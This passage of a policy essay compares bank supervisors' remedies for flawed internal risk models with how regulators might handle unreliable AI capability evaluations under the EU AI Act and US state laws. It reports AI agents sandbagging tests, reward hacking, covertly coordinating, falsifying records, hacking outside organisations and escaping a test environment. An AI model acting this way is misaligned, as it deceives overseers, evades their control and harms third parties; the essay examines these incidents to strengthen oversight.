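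Research on supervisory scrutiny itself is scarcer. *The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-wide Stress Test* (Kok, Müller, Ongena and Pancaro, 2023) found that banks in the 2016 test later reduced their credit risk compared with banks outside it. The effect was stronger at banks that supervisors had questioned more intensively, and it depended on the bank having a strong risk management culture. Higher capital charges did not have a similar effect.

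The result does not carry over directly to model investigations, because a stress test is a different exercise and the banks in it were larger than the others. But it fits the ECB's decision to rely mainly on the obligation and use the limitation to cover the capital shortfall. It also suggests that an add-on with little follow-up would protect creditors but do little to improve the bank.

### When checking makes a bank learn less

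Supervisors depend on information that only the bank can produce, and closer monitoring can lead the bank to produce less of it. In the theory set out in *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2019), a bank can develop several models of the same risk and choose which to show the regulator. The regulator can discover the others by monitoring the bank, but a bank that expects the regulator to find an unfavourable model has less reason to develop it.

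In a hypothetical example, a bank can spend €2 million on a second model of one portfolio, based on better data. The new model is equally likely to show lower risk, which would cut the bank's capital costs by €10 million, or higher risk, which would raise them by €10 million. The bank will always report lower risk, but if nobody checks, it will hide higher risk. It then expects to gain €3 million, which is half of €10 million less the €2 million cost. If inspectors are certain to find everything, the possible gain and loss cancel out and the bank expects to lose the €2 million. It therefore does not build the model, and neither the bank nor the supervisor learns the true risk.

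Leitner and Yilmaz found that intensive monitoring is best when the bank's private gain from information is either high or low. In the example, if the second model also gave the bank €3 million in better lending decisions, the bank would build it however closely inspectors looked. If the model cost €6 million and had no other use, the bank would not build it even without inspections, so monitoring would not discourage investment. The difficult cases are in between, where the bank would invest in a better model mainly in the hope of a lower capital requirement.

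There is some evidence that stricter supervision can make banks' risk models less informative. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares loans to the same companies from banks that moved to ECB supervision and banks that stayed under national supervisors. The banks under the ECB had to hold more capital for the same borrower, and the ECB removed the favourable treatment that national supervisors had given larger banks. But those banks' risk models also became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks. The study cannot show that the banks chose to learn less about risk, because standardised modelling rules could also have made them discard useful information.

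### Whether a graduated penalty avoids the problem

A penalty that rises only with the severity of the fault gives a bank no incentive to look for faults. An accurate capital requirement rises after bad news by about as much as it falls after good news, so the bank gains nothing on average from finding out and still has to pay for the model. Supervisors can help by making the consequences depend on how the fault came to light, or by charging the bank for not knowing. The table applies several policies to the same €2 million model.

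| Supervisor's policy | What the bank does with bad news | Gain from building the model |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections | Hides it | €3 million |
| One-in-four chance of inspection | Hides it | €1.75 million |
| Certain inspection | Cannot hide it | Loss of €2 million |
| One-in-four chance, €40 million fine for hiding | Reports it | Loss of €2 million |
| One-in-four chance, €10 million fine for hiding, cost of a reported fault cut to €4 million | Reports it | €1 million |
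| One-in-four chance, €40 million fine for hiding, €3 million charge for not building the model | Reports it | €1 million, compared with not building |

The large fine makes the bank honest about what it knows, but it also discourages the bank from finding out, for the same reason that guaranteed inspection does. The last two policies lead the bank to build the model and report the result.

If a supervisor lowers the capital requirement for a fault because the bank reported it, creditors are less protected against a known risk, and the bank gains the competitive advantage that FI wanted to remove at SEB. The supervisor can instead apply the full multiplier immediately but give the bank a longer deadline, waive the fine and inspect the repair sooner. Whether this changes a bank's behaviour depends on how much the bank fears fines and delays compared with extra capital.

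Requiring more capital when a bank knows too little about its risk fits the existing rules better. Banks must already add a margin to their estimates when data are limited, and the ECB's foundation floors apply when nobody can measure the error. Both give a bank a reason to collect better data if it expects the data to show lower risk. They work less well on a bank that already suspects its risk is above the floor, because better data would only raise its requirement. Supervisors must also be able to tell when a bank has failed to investigate its risk, which is another reason to inspect the people who validate models as well as the models.

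Supervisors currently reward disclosure unevenly. The ECB had less scope for leniency towards BofA Securities Europe because the bank had not found the problem itself, so disclosure has some influence on fines. But ANZ New Zealand lost its permission after reporting its own breach, and a limitation is normally the same size whether the bank or an inspector found the fault. A bank can still save money by staying quiet about an error in its favour if inspectors have no plans to examine the model, and the ECB's new approval process gives the bank's own control staff more of the responsibility for reporting such errors.

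## When an AI developer's own evaluations cannot be relied on

The developer of an advanced AI model, like a bank whose risk model errs in its favour, can gain by not looking hard for problems, because the results of its own tests help decide how strictly it protects the model. Those tests have had the same three faults as banks' models: understated risk, errors that nobody can measure and weak controls. The European Commission can take several steps before it fines a developer or bans a model, but American state laws provide for very few such steps.

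### What the evaluations decide

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds in advance and link them to safeguards. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, has made such frameworks compulsory since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a framework must describe how the developer:

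1. defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests whether a model has reached them;
2. applies safeguards based on the results;
3. reviews the results and the safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

Suppose a framework requires stronger security and stricter limits on users once a model can complete half of 40 difficult hacking tasks. A model that completes 19 can be released with ordinary safeguards, but one more success would trigger the stricter requirements. A low result therefore saves the developer money and time, much as a low PD estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold. The developer gains most from a lower score near the threshold, where one or two tasks can decide which safeguards apply.

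An AI developer controls more of its risk assessment than a bank does. A bank only supplies estimates to a common formula, whereas a developer chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides which safeguards follow. The developer can also revise its framework without approval, and SB 53 only requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

It is harder to tell whether this incentive lowers the results. Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same company, but an AI model usually has one developer, so a second estimate requires an outside evaluator with enough access to produce one.

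### Tests that understate what a model can do

Evaluators have to bring out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model better tools, let it make more attempts or train it further on the type of task. If they do too little of this, they underestimate the model's ability.

The number of attempts alone can greatly affect an evaluation's result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no successes and might report that the model can't do it. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts should expect about 50 successes.

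Weak elicitation, in which a test fails to draw out a model's full capability, is the AI counterpart of a bank leaving defaults out of its data. Evaluators can repeat the test with more attempts and better tools, see how far the score rises and correct the result. They can still miss a technique that somebody discovers after release, so the corrected score is a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

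A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a more awkward problem. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Today's models are much more capable, so the 2025 result is probably a poor guide to how well they do now.

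A model that recognises a test will not necessarily change its answers, but some models have done so when they had a reason. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which models received an arithmetic test along with documents about what would follow from a high score. When the documents implied that developers would respond to a good result by removing the model's arithmetic ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99% to 34%. Because the researchers constructed this situation, the result shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often models do so. It also suggests that repeating a test may not help, because the model may recognise the repeat as well.

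### Tests that run out of difficulty

A test also stops being informative when models can do nearly everything in it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). If a model completes almost all of them, METR can tell that the model's time horizon is long, but not how long.

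METR has since built harder tasks. In November 2026 its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace models would take about seven months to outgrow a set of tasks that extends to 100 hours. Human performance is also becoming less useful as a standard of comparison, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

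Replacing the tasks changes the scale. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Over a year, the first figure implies a tenfold increase and the second a seventeenfold one. METR considered the new set an improvement but acknowledged that it probably measured a slightly different trend. If a developer's threshold depends on a score like this, the choice of tasks could decide whether a model crosses it.

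Scores can also overstate what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR does not report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because it would need many more tasks. Even a model that never failed would have to complete about 300 of them before an evaluator could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. Banks have the same shortage of data when they estimate how often large companies default on loans.

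METR is an independent evaluator, but developers face the same limits in their own tests. One reasonable response is to stop relying on the measurement. In May 2025 the developer Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as precautionary. This resembles the foundation floors that the ECB imposed when nobody could measure a bank's LGD, except that Anthropic imposed the safeguards on itself.

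### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, controls failed during a test that OpenAI was running on tens of thousands of AI agents. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of tasks that measures whether agents can exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

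METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents falsified small parts of their own records, and METR believes the scorer would have accepted some answers obtained by cheating.

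On 19 July, five agents built on the work of other agents to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

Cheating on a test like ExploitGym makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error for someone choosing safeguards. But if a developer's agents can change evaluation settings, the developer cannot be sure every change will raise the score. It also has less reason to trust other results from the same systems, just as a bank's weak validation casts doubt on models that inspectors have not yet examined.

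By cooperating, the agents also reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. A score for isolated agents would therefore have understated what a group could do, even without any cheating.

The investigation was much lighter than a bank inspection. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and its plans for repair were outside the scope.

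OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it noted. A bank can dispute an ECB inspection report in writing but cannot delete passages from it. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

METR also acknowledged that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A bank supervisor can worry less about this because it does not need an invitation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

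Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In the year before that, according to the Commission's guidance on the Act, the office received information from developers and discussed with them how to improve their risk assessments. Developers chose whether to give it access to their models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had granted the Commission access to a new model while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access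 to its Mythos model.

The Commission now has several powers between asking questions and imposing a fine:

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether a developer complies |
| Test the model, itself or through independent experts | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a "systemic" (large-scale) risk |
| Request safeguards | Its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
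| Make a developer's promises binding | The developer offers them during a formal dialogue |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, refused access, ignored a requested measure or supplied misleading information |

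The powers come from *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act. This Article 101 is unrelated to the Article 101 that governs banks' models. The Commission does not have to follow the order of the table. It can also block a model from the market as an urgent interim measure, before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out that power and explains how the Commission can test a model.

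When the Commission tests a model, it can demand the same level of access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot learn what the Commission tested. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months.

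The Commission has less power to order a repair. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representation. The duty to evaluate the most advanced models and reduce their systemic risks is in Article 55, which Article 93 does not mention. On a strict reading, the Commission cannot tell a developer to fix its tests by a deadline, the way the ECB does when it imposes an obligation. It would have to either run its own evaluation and find a serious risk, accept a promise from the developer, restrict the model, or fine the developer for the breach. A developer facing a restriction or a fine would probably make the promise, so the gap may matter less in practice.

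In August, the Commission took its first step under these powers by requesting information from more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests that the Commission has described cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

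Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's reading has some support in Article 92, which lets the AI Office question a developer about its "internal testing" before asking for access to a model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a developer's tests only through models already on the market, and not while the developer is using the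 results to decide whether to release a model.

Staffing is another constraint. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. That is little more than one safety staff member for each company that received a request in August. The office was adding 38 people in July. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

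### What American states can do

California and New York require the same framework and the same published reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main duties in both states apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table draws on the text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

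| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Filing needed to develop or release a model | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
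| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

SB 53 provides no steps between these reports and a penalty, which the state's Attorney General must seek in court. It gives no official the power to test a model, order a developer to repair its evaluations or restrict a model during the repair. A wrong result may not be a violation, because the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can also face a penalty for departing from its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less there.

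The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while the EU's 3% maximum would cost it $600 million. Publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably deter such a developer more than the penalty does. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

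It is also unclear how well the reporting duty fits an incident like OpenAI's. Nobody died, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that the law counts as catastrophic. The closest definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, but ExploitGym tested hacking ability, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The developer still has to judge for itself whether its model's behaviour shows a material increase in that risk.

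New York's disclosure statement is a little like a bank's permission, because a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without one. But it only has to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not cover the reliability of its tests. The state has more room to add steps later, because the law gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and so has experience attaching terms to an approval. The statute itself has no graduated remedies, and the main penalties again depend on the Attorney General going to court.

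Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal weak tests or poor controls before they cause harm, which a published framework or an incident report is unlikely to do. But an auditor's finding does not by itself restrict a model. The audits begin in 2028, and if METR's trend holds until then, the length of task that models can complete will have grown about twelvefold.

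## Graduated remedies for AI developers, and where the comparison fails

A supervisor could treat an unreliable AI evaluation much as bank supervisors treat a weak risk model. It could order a repair, scale up the result, assume the worst until the developer proves otherwise, bring in outside testers or stop accepting the developer's results. Developers have already proposed or adopted some of these measures. The harder problem is that bank supervisors can express almost any doubt about a model as an amount of capital, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

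### Matching each remedy to a fault

The most useful precedents come from Anthropic. Its own policy requires it to apply stronger safeguards to a model unless it has determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside a company with an employee's access, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

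| Fault in the evaluation | Bank remedy | AI equivalent | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable weakness in method or records | Obligation | Release with a binding repair deadline | Suggestion; the EU can already make a developer's promises binding |
| Test understates ability by a measurable amount | Multiplier | Safety margin on measured ability | Suggestion; Anthropic's policy has a margin without a number |
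| Nobody can measure the error | Floor | Treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise | Anthropic, for its own models |
| Tests are weak in one risk area | Partial use | Compulsory outside testing in that area | Amodei proposes testing and auditing in general; limiting it to the weak area is a suggestion |
| Controls over testing have failed | Revocation | Developer's own results no longer count | Suggestion |

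The entries marked as suggestions are made here by analogy with banking and do not come from an existing proposal.

### Release with a repair deadline

If a developer tested its model's hacking skills with too few attempts at each task, the supervisor could allow the release but require the developer to repeat the test with many more attempts and report the result within 30 days. Until then, the developer could sell access only to customers whose identity it had checked. This restriction plays the same role as the limitation that the ECB usually attaches to an obligation. Without it, a developer that expected bad results would benefit from finishing the test as late as possible.

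A deadline for repairing a test only makes sense if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards on the day the repaired test shows a problem, but one that has published the model's weights cannot, because anyone may have copied them. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the supervisor would need to make repairing the test a condition of release.

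### A safety margin on measured ability

"Sufficiently far below" lets the developer choose the size of the margin. A multiplier would fix the margin in advance. The easiest example uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, and the developer measures its latest model at 18 hours. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, according to METR's November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). If the developer's models follow that trend:

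1. The threshold is log₂(40 ÷ 18), or 1.15, doublings away. At 3.6 months each, that is about 4.1 months.
2. With a multiplier of 2, the model counts as having a horizon of 36 hours.
3. The threshold is then log₂(40 ÷ 36), or 0.15, doublings away, which is about 0.5 months.

The multiplier of 2 brings the trigger forward by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. A multiplier of m brings it forward by 3.6 × log₂(m) months, whatever the measured horizon.

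| Multiplier | Horizon that counts | Time until the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 hours | 4.1 months |
| 1.25 | 22.5 hours | 3.0 months |
| 1.5 | 27 hours | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 36 hours | 0.5 months |
| 2.5 | 45 hours | Already triggered |

The best evidence for the size of the multiplier is a repeat of the test by an outside evaluator. If an evaluator with better tools measures 27 hours for a model that the developer measured at 18, the multiplier is 27 ÷ 18, or 1.5. The ECB derived its probability-of-default multipliers in the same way, by redoing the bank's calculation correctly.

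A supervisor could also use the margin to allow time to build the stronger safeguards. If they take six months to build, the trigger has to come six months early, which requires a multiplier of about 3.2 on the current trend. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, a multiplier of 2 would give only 2.5 months, so the margin would have to grow as progress sped up.

Multiplying a bank's LGD estimates by 1.3 immediately raises RWA by 30%, whatever the estimates were, but multiplying an AI developer's measured time horizon by 2 has no effect until the measurement reaches 20 hours, when it triggers the whole set of safeguards. A developer far below that threshold therefore has little reason to repair its test, while one just below it has a strong reason to dispute whether the multiplier should be 1.9 or 2.1. Intermediate thresholds would soften this. For example, a developer could owe the supervisor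 a detailed report when the multiplied figure reaches 10 hours and an outside test at 20, before the full safeguards apply at 40.

### Assuming that the model has crossed the threshold

Anthropic applied this default to itself when it adopted precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had found the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested before.

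Anthropic noted that tests take longer to show whether a model has crossed a threshold as the model gets closer to it, so it released Opus 4 with the safeguards on and kept testing. Anthropic might remove the safeguards if the tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The safeguards were narrow. AI classifiers screened requests and answers and blocked those that could help with such weapons, at first only biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. The ECB's foundation floors are similarly narrow, because they leave a bank's PD model in use.

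The decision also shows that a self-imposed default lacks an outside supervisor. Anthropic itself decided that it was in doubt and would decide when the doubt had ended, whereas a bank has to wait for the ECB to lift a floor. The default was also fairly easy for Anthropic to follow, because it had started preparing the safeguards early so that it could practise using them. A developer with no safeguards ready would have to delay its release, so it would have a much stronger incentive to conclude that its model was safely below the threshold.

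In Leitner and Yilmaz's theory, a bank can gain by avoiding a test. If a supervisor imposed the default, a developer could no longer gain this way, because having no result would be as bad for it as failing. It would therefore have a reason to run a good test whenever it thought the model might pass.

The default needs an upper limit, though, because a developer's framework usually has several thresholds, and an untested model would otherwise count as having crossed all of them. Anthropic dealt with this by determining that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter level of safeguards. A supervisor could assume that a model is one level above the last one an accepted test established, and require a new test to rule out anything higher.

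### Outside testing in one risk area

In the AI version of partial use, a developer with sound biology tests but weak hacking tests could keep relying on its biology tests while an outside evaluator took over the hacking tests.

METR has carried out roughly this kind of assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, though Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Such a finding would matter a great deal to a supervisor setting deadlines or margins.

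Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid giving competitors information that could speed up their work. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but a compulsory test could address it by giving the supervisor the full report and the public a redacted one. The ECB already reads inspection reports that a bank's competitors never see.

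An AI model's risk areas are less separate than a bank's portfolios. A bank's mortgage model can be excellent while its company model is poor, because different staff built them from different data. A developer usually tests hacking and AI research skills with much of the same software and elicitation methods. If an outside evaluator finds that poor tools lowered the hacking score, they probably lowered the research score as well. A supervisor should therefore extend outside testing to other risk areas sooner than it would move a second bank portfolio to the standardised approach.

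### When the developer's results stop counting

In the AI equivalent of revocation, the supervisor would rule that only an outside evaluator's results can show that a model is below a threshold. Where no outside result exists, the conservative default would apply. This would not ban the model.

This remedy suits a breakdown of control better than a low score. ANZ New Zealand lost its permission even though nobody claimed its figure was wrong. A comparable case would be a developer whose agents had changed evaluation settings, as OpenAI's did in July, and that could not show which results were affected. People outside the company would have no reason to believe the scores, even if they were accurate.

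The developer should keep running its own tests during the ruling, as a failed trading desk keeps running its model. The supervisor could compare the two sets of results and let the developer use its own again once they had agreed closely on, say, three successive AI models. This would preserve the developer's incentive to fix its tests, which a permanent ruling would remove. The supervisor would also learn whether the developer's results had been too low all along.

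The main obstacle is the shortage of evaluators. If outside testing takes two months, the frontier advances by almost 50% while the developer waits, so after a ruling, the wait for testing could set the developer back more than the safeguards do. A supervisor with few testers might hesitate to make the ruling, much as a bank supervisor without a usable standardised approach would hesitate to revoke permission for an internal model.

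### Perplexity as a common unit

Banking remedies are easy to compare because they can be measured in capital. A supervisor can see that one correction costs a bank €16 million in capital and another €328 million, and can add the two together. Remedies for AI developers, such as a filter on biology questions or better protection for a model's weights, have no common unit, so "a slightly larger remedy" has no clear meaning and capital add-ons have no direct counterpart.

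In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of a word as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

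The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki places the next important range at 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, these losses are perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.0. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, which in banking terms is a condition.

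On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, included the measure in the company's broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The burden of proof would fall on the company that wants to continue, as it does under Article 101 of the Capital Requirements Directive.

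Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or attach a consequence to a breach, so it lacks most of what would make it a remedy. Downes (2026), who comments on technology and education, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards could bind a developer if somebody else judged the demonstration. OpenAI also reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment. The pause is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop to its own disadvantage, though OpenAI alone chose when to start again.

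### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The Japanese site that published oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

1. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
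2. A developer can shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
3. A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The first objection is easy to see in the figures that oaoage reproduces. The index is Anthropic's combined score across many tests of ability.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
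| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped developers at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes the same gap between GPT-4o and o3 and adds that a developer held at the limit could spend the time finding better training methods, and might then advance faster once the limit loosened.

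The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Each developer measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan's and Pachocki's scales do not match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that developers split text into fragments differently, which changes the score. He reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspects that a measurement artefact explains the shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI concedes its test data are limited. Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on.

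Kaplan's first and third objections count against using loss alone, and bank regulation suggests an answer to them. The output floor is a cruder measure of risk than a bank's models, but it limits how far they can lower required capital because the bank must satisfy both. If developers faced limits on both loss and a capability index, with the stricter one applying, an index limit of 145 would have caught o3. More effort on reinforcement learning would then bring a developer closer to the index limit. Kaplan also prefers several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

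The objection that a developer could shift the figure is harder to answer, because the company with the most to gain reports it. GPT-4.5's loss is about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, so a bias far smaller than the one Behn and colleagues found in German banks' estimates of default probability could hide a whole generation of progress. One answer is to have an outside evaluator test every model on the same secret text and report the loss per character, so that differences in how developers split text into tokens don't affect the comparison.

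Anthropic's index needs the same treatment. According to public notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research organisation of that name and added mostly internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Replacing OpenAI's private code with Anthropic's private tests would still leave a supervisor with a unit it could not check.

### Compute as an alternative unit

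Computing power has the advantage that an auditor can count it, but a threshold set in operations gradually becomes too lenient. As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released this year used less than that in a single training run.

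Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid part of this problem by proposing a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that goes to research on making models more capable. Developers would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Their example developer spends 64% on such research, and they discuss a cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over.

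The share could also serve as the missing add-on, though Larsen and Dean do not propose this use. A supervisor might lower a developer's cap by five percentage points for each severe fault in its evaluations and restore the points after each repair. Like extra capital, this penalty would burden the developer from the first day, grow in small steps and end with the repair. The developer could use the freed computing power for customers or safety research.

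Such a cap would create a boundary problem, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable, and developers would have an incentive to label it as safety work. Banks face the same temptation when they assign positions to the trading book or the banking book. The add-on would also not address the danger of the model already in use, which the developer could leave running while it accepted slower research.

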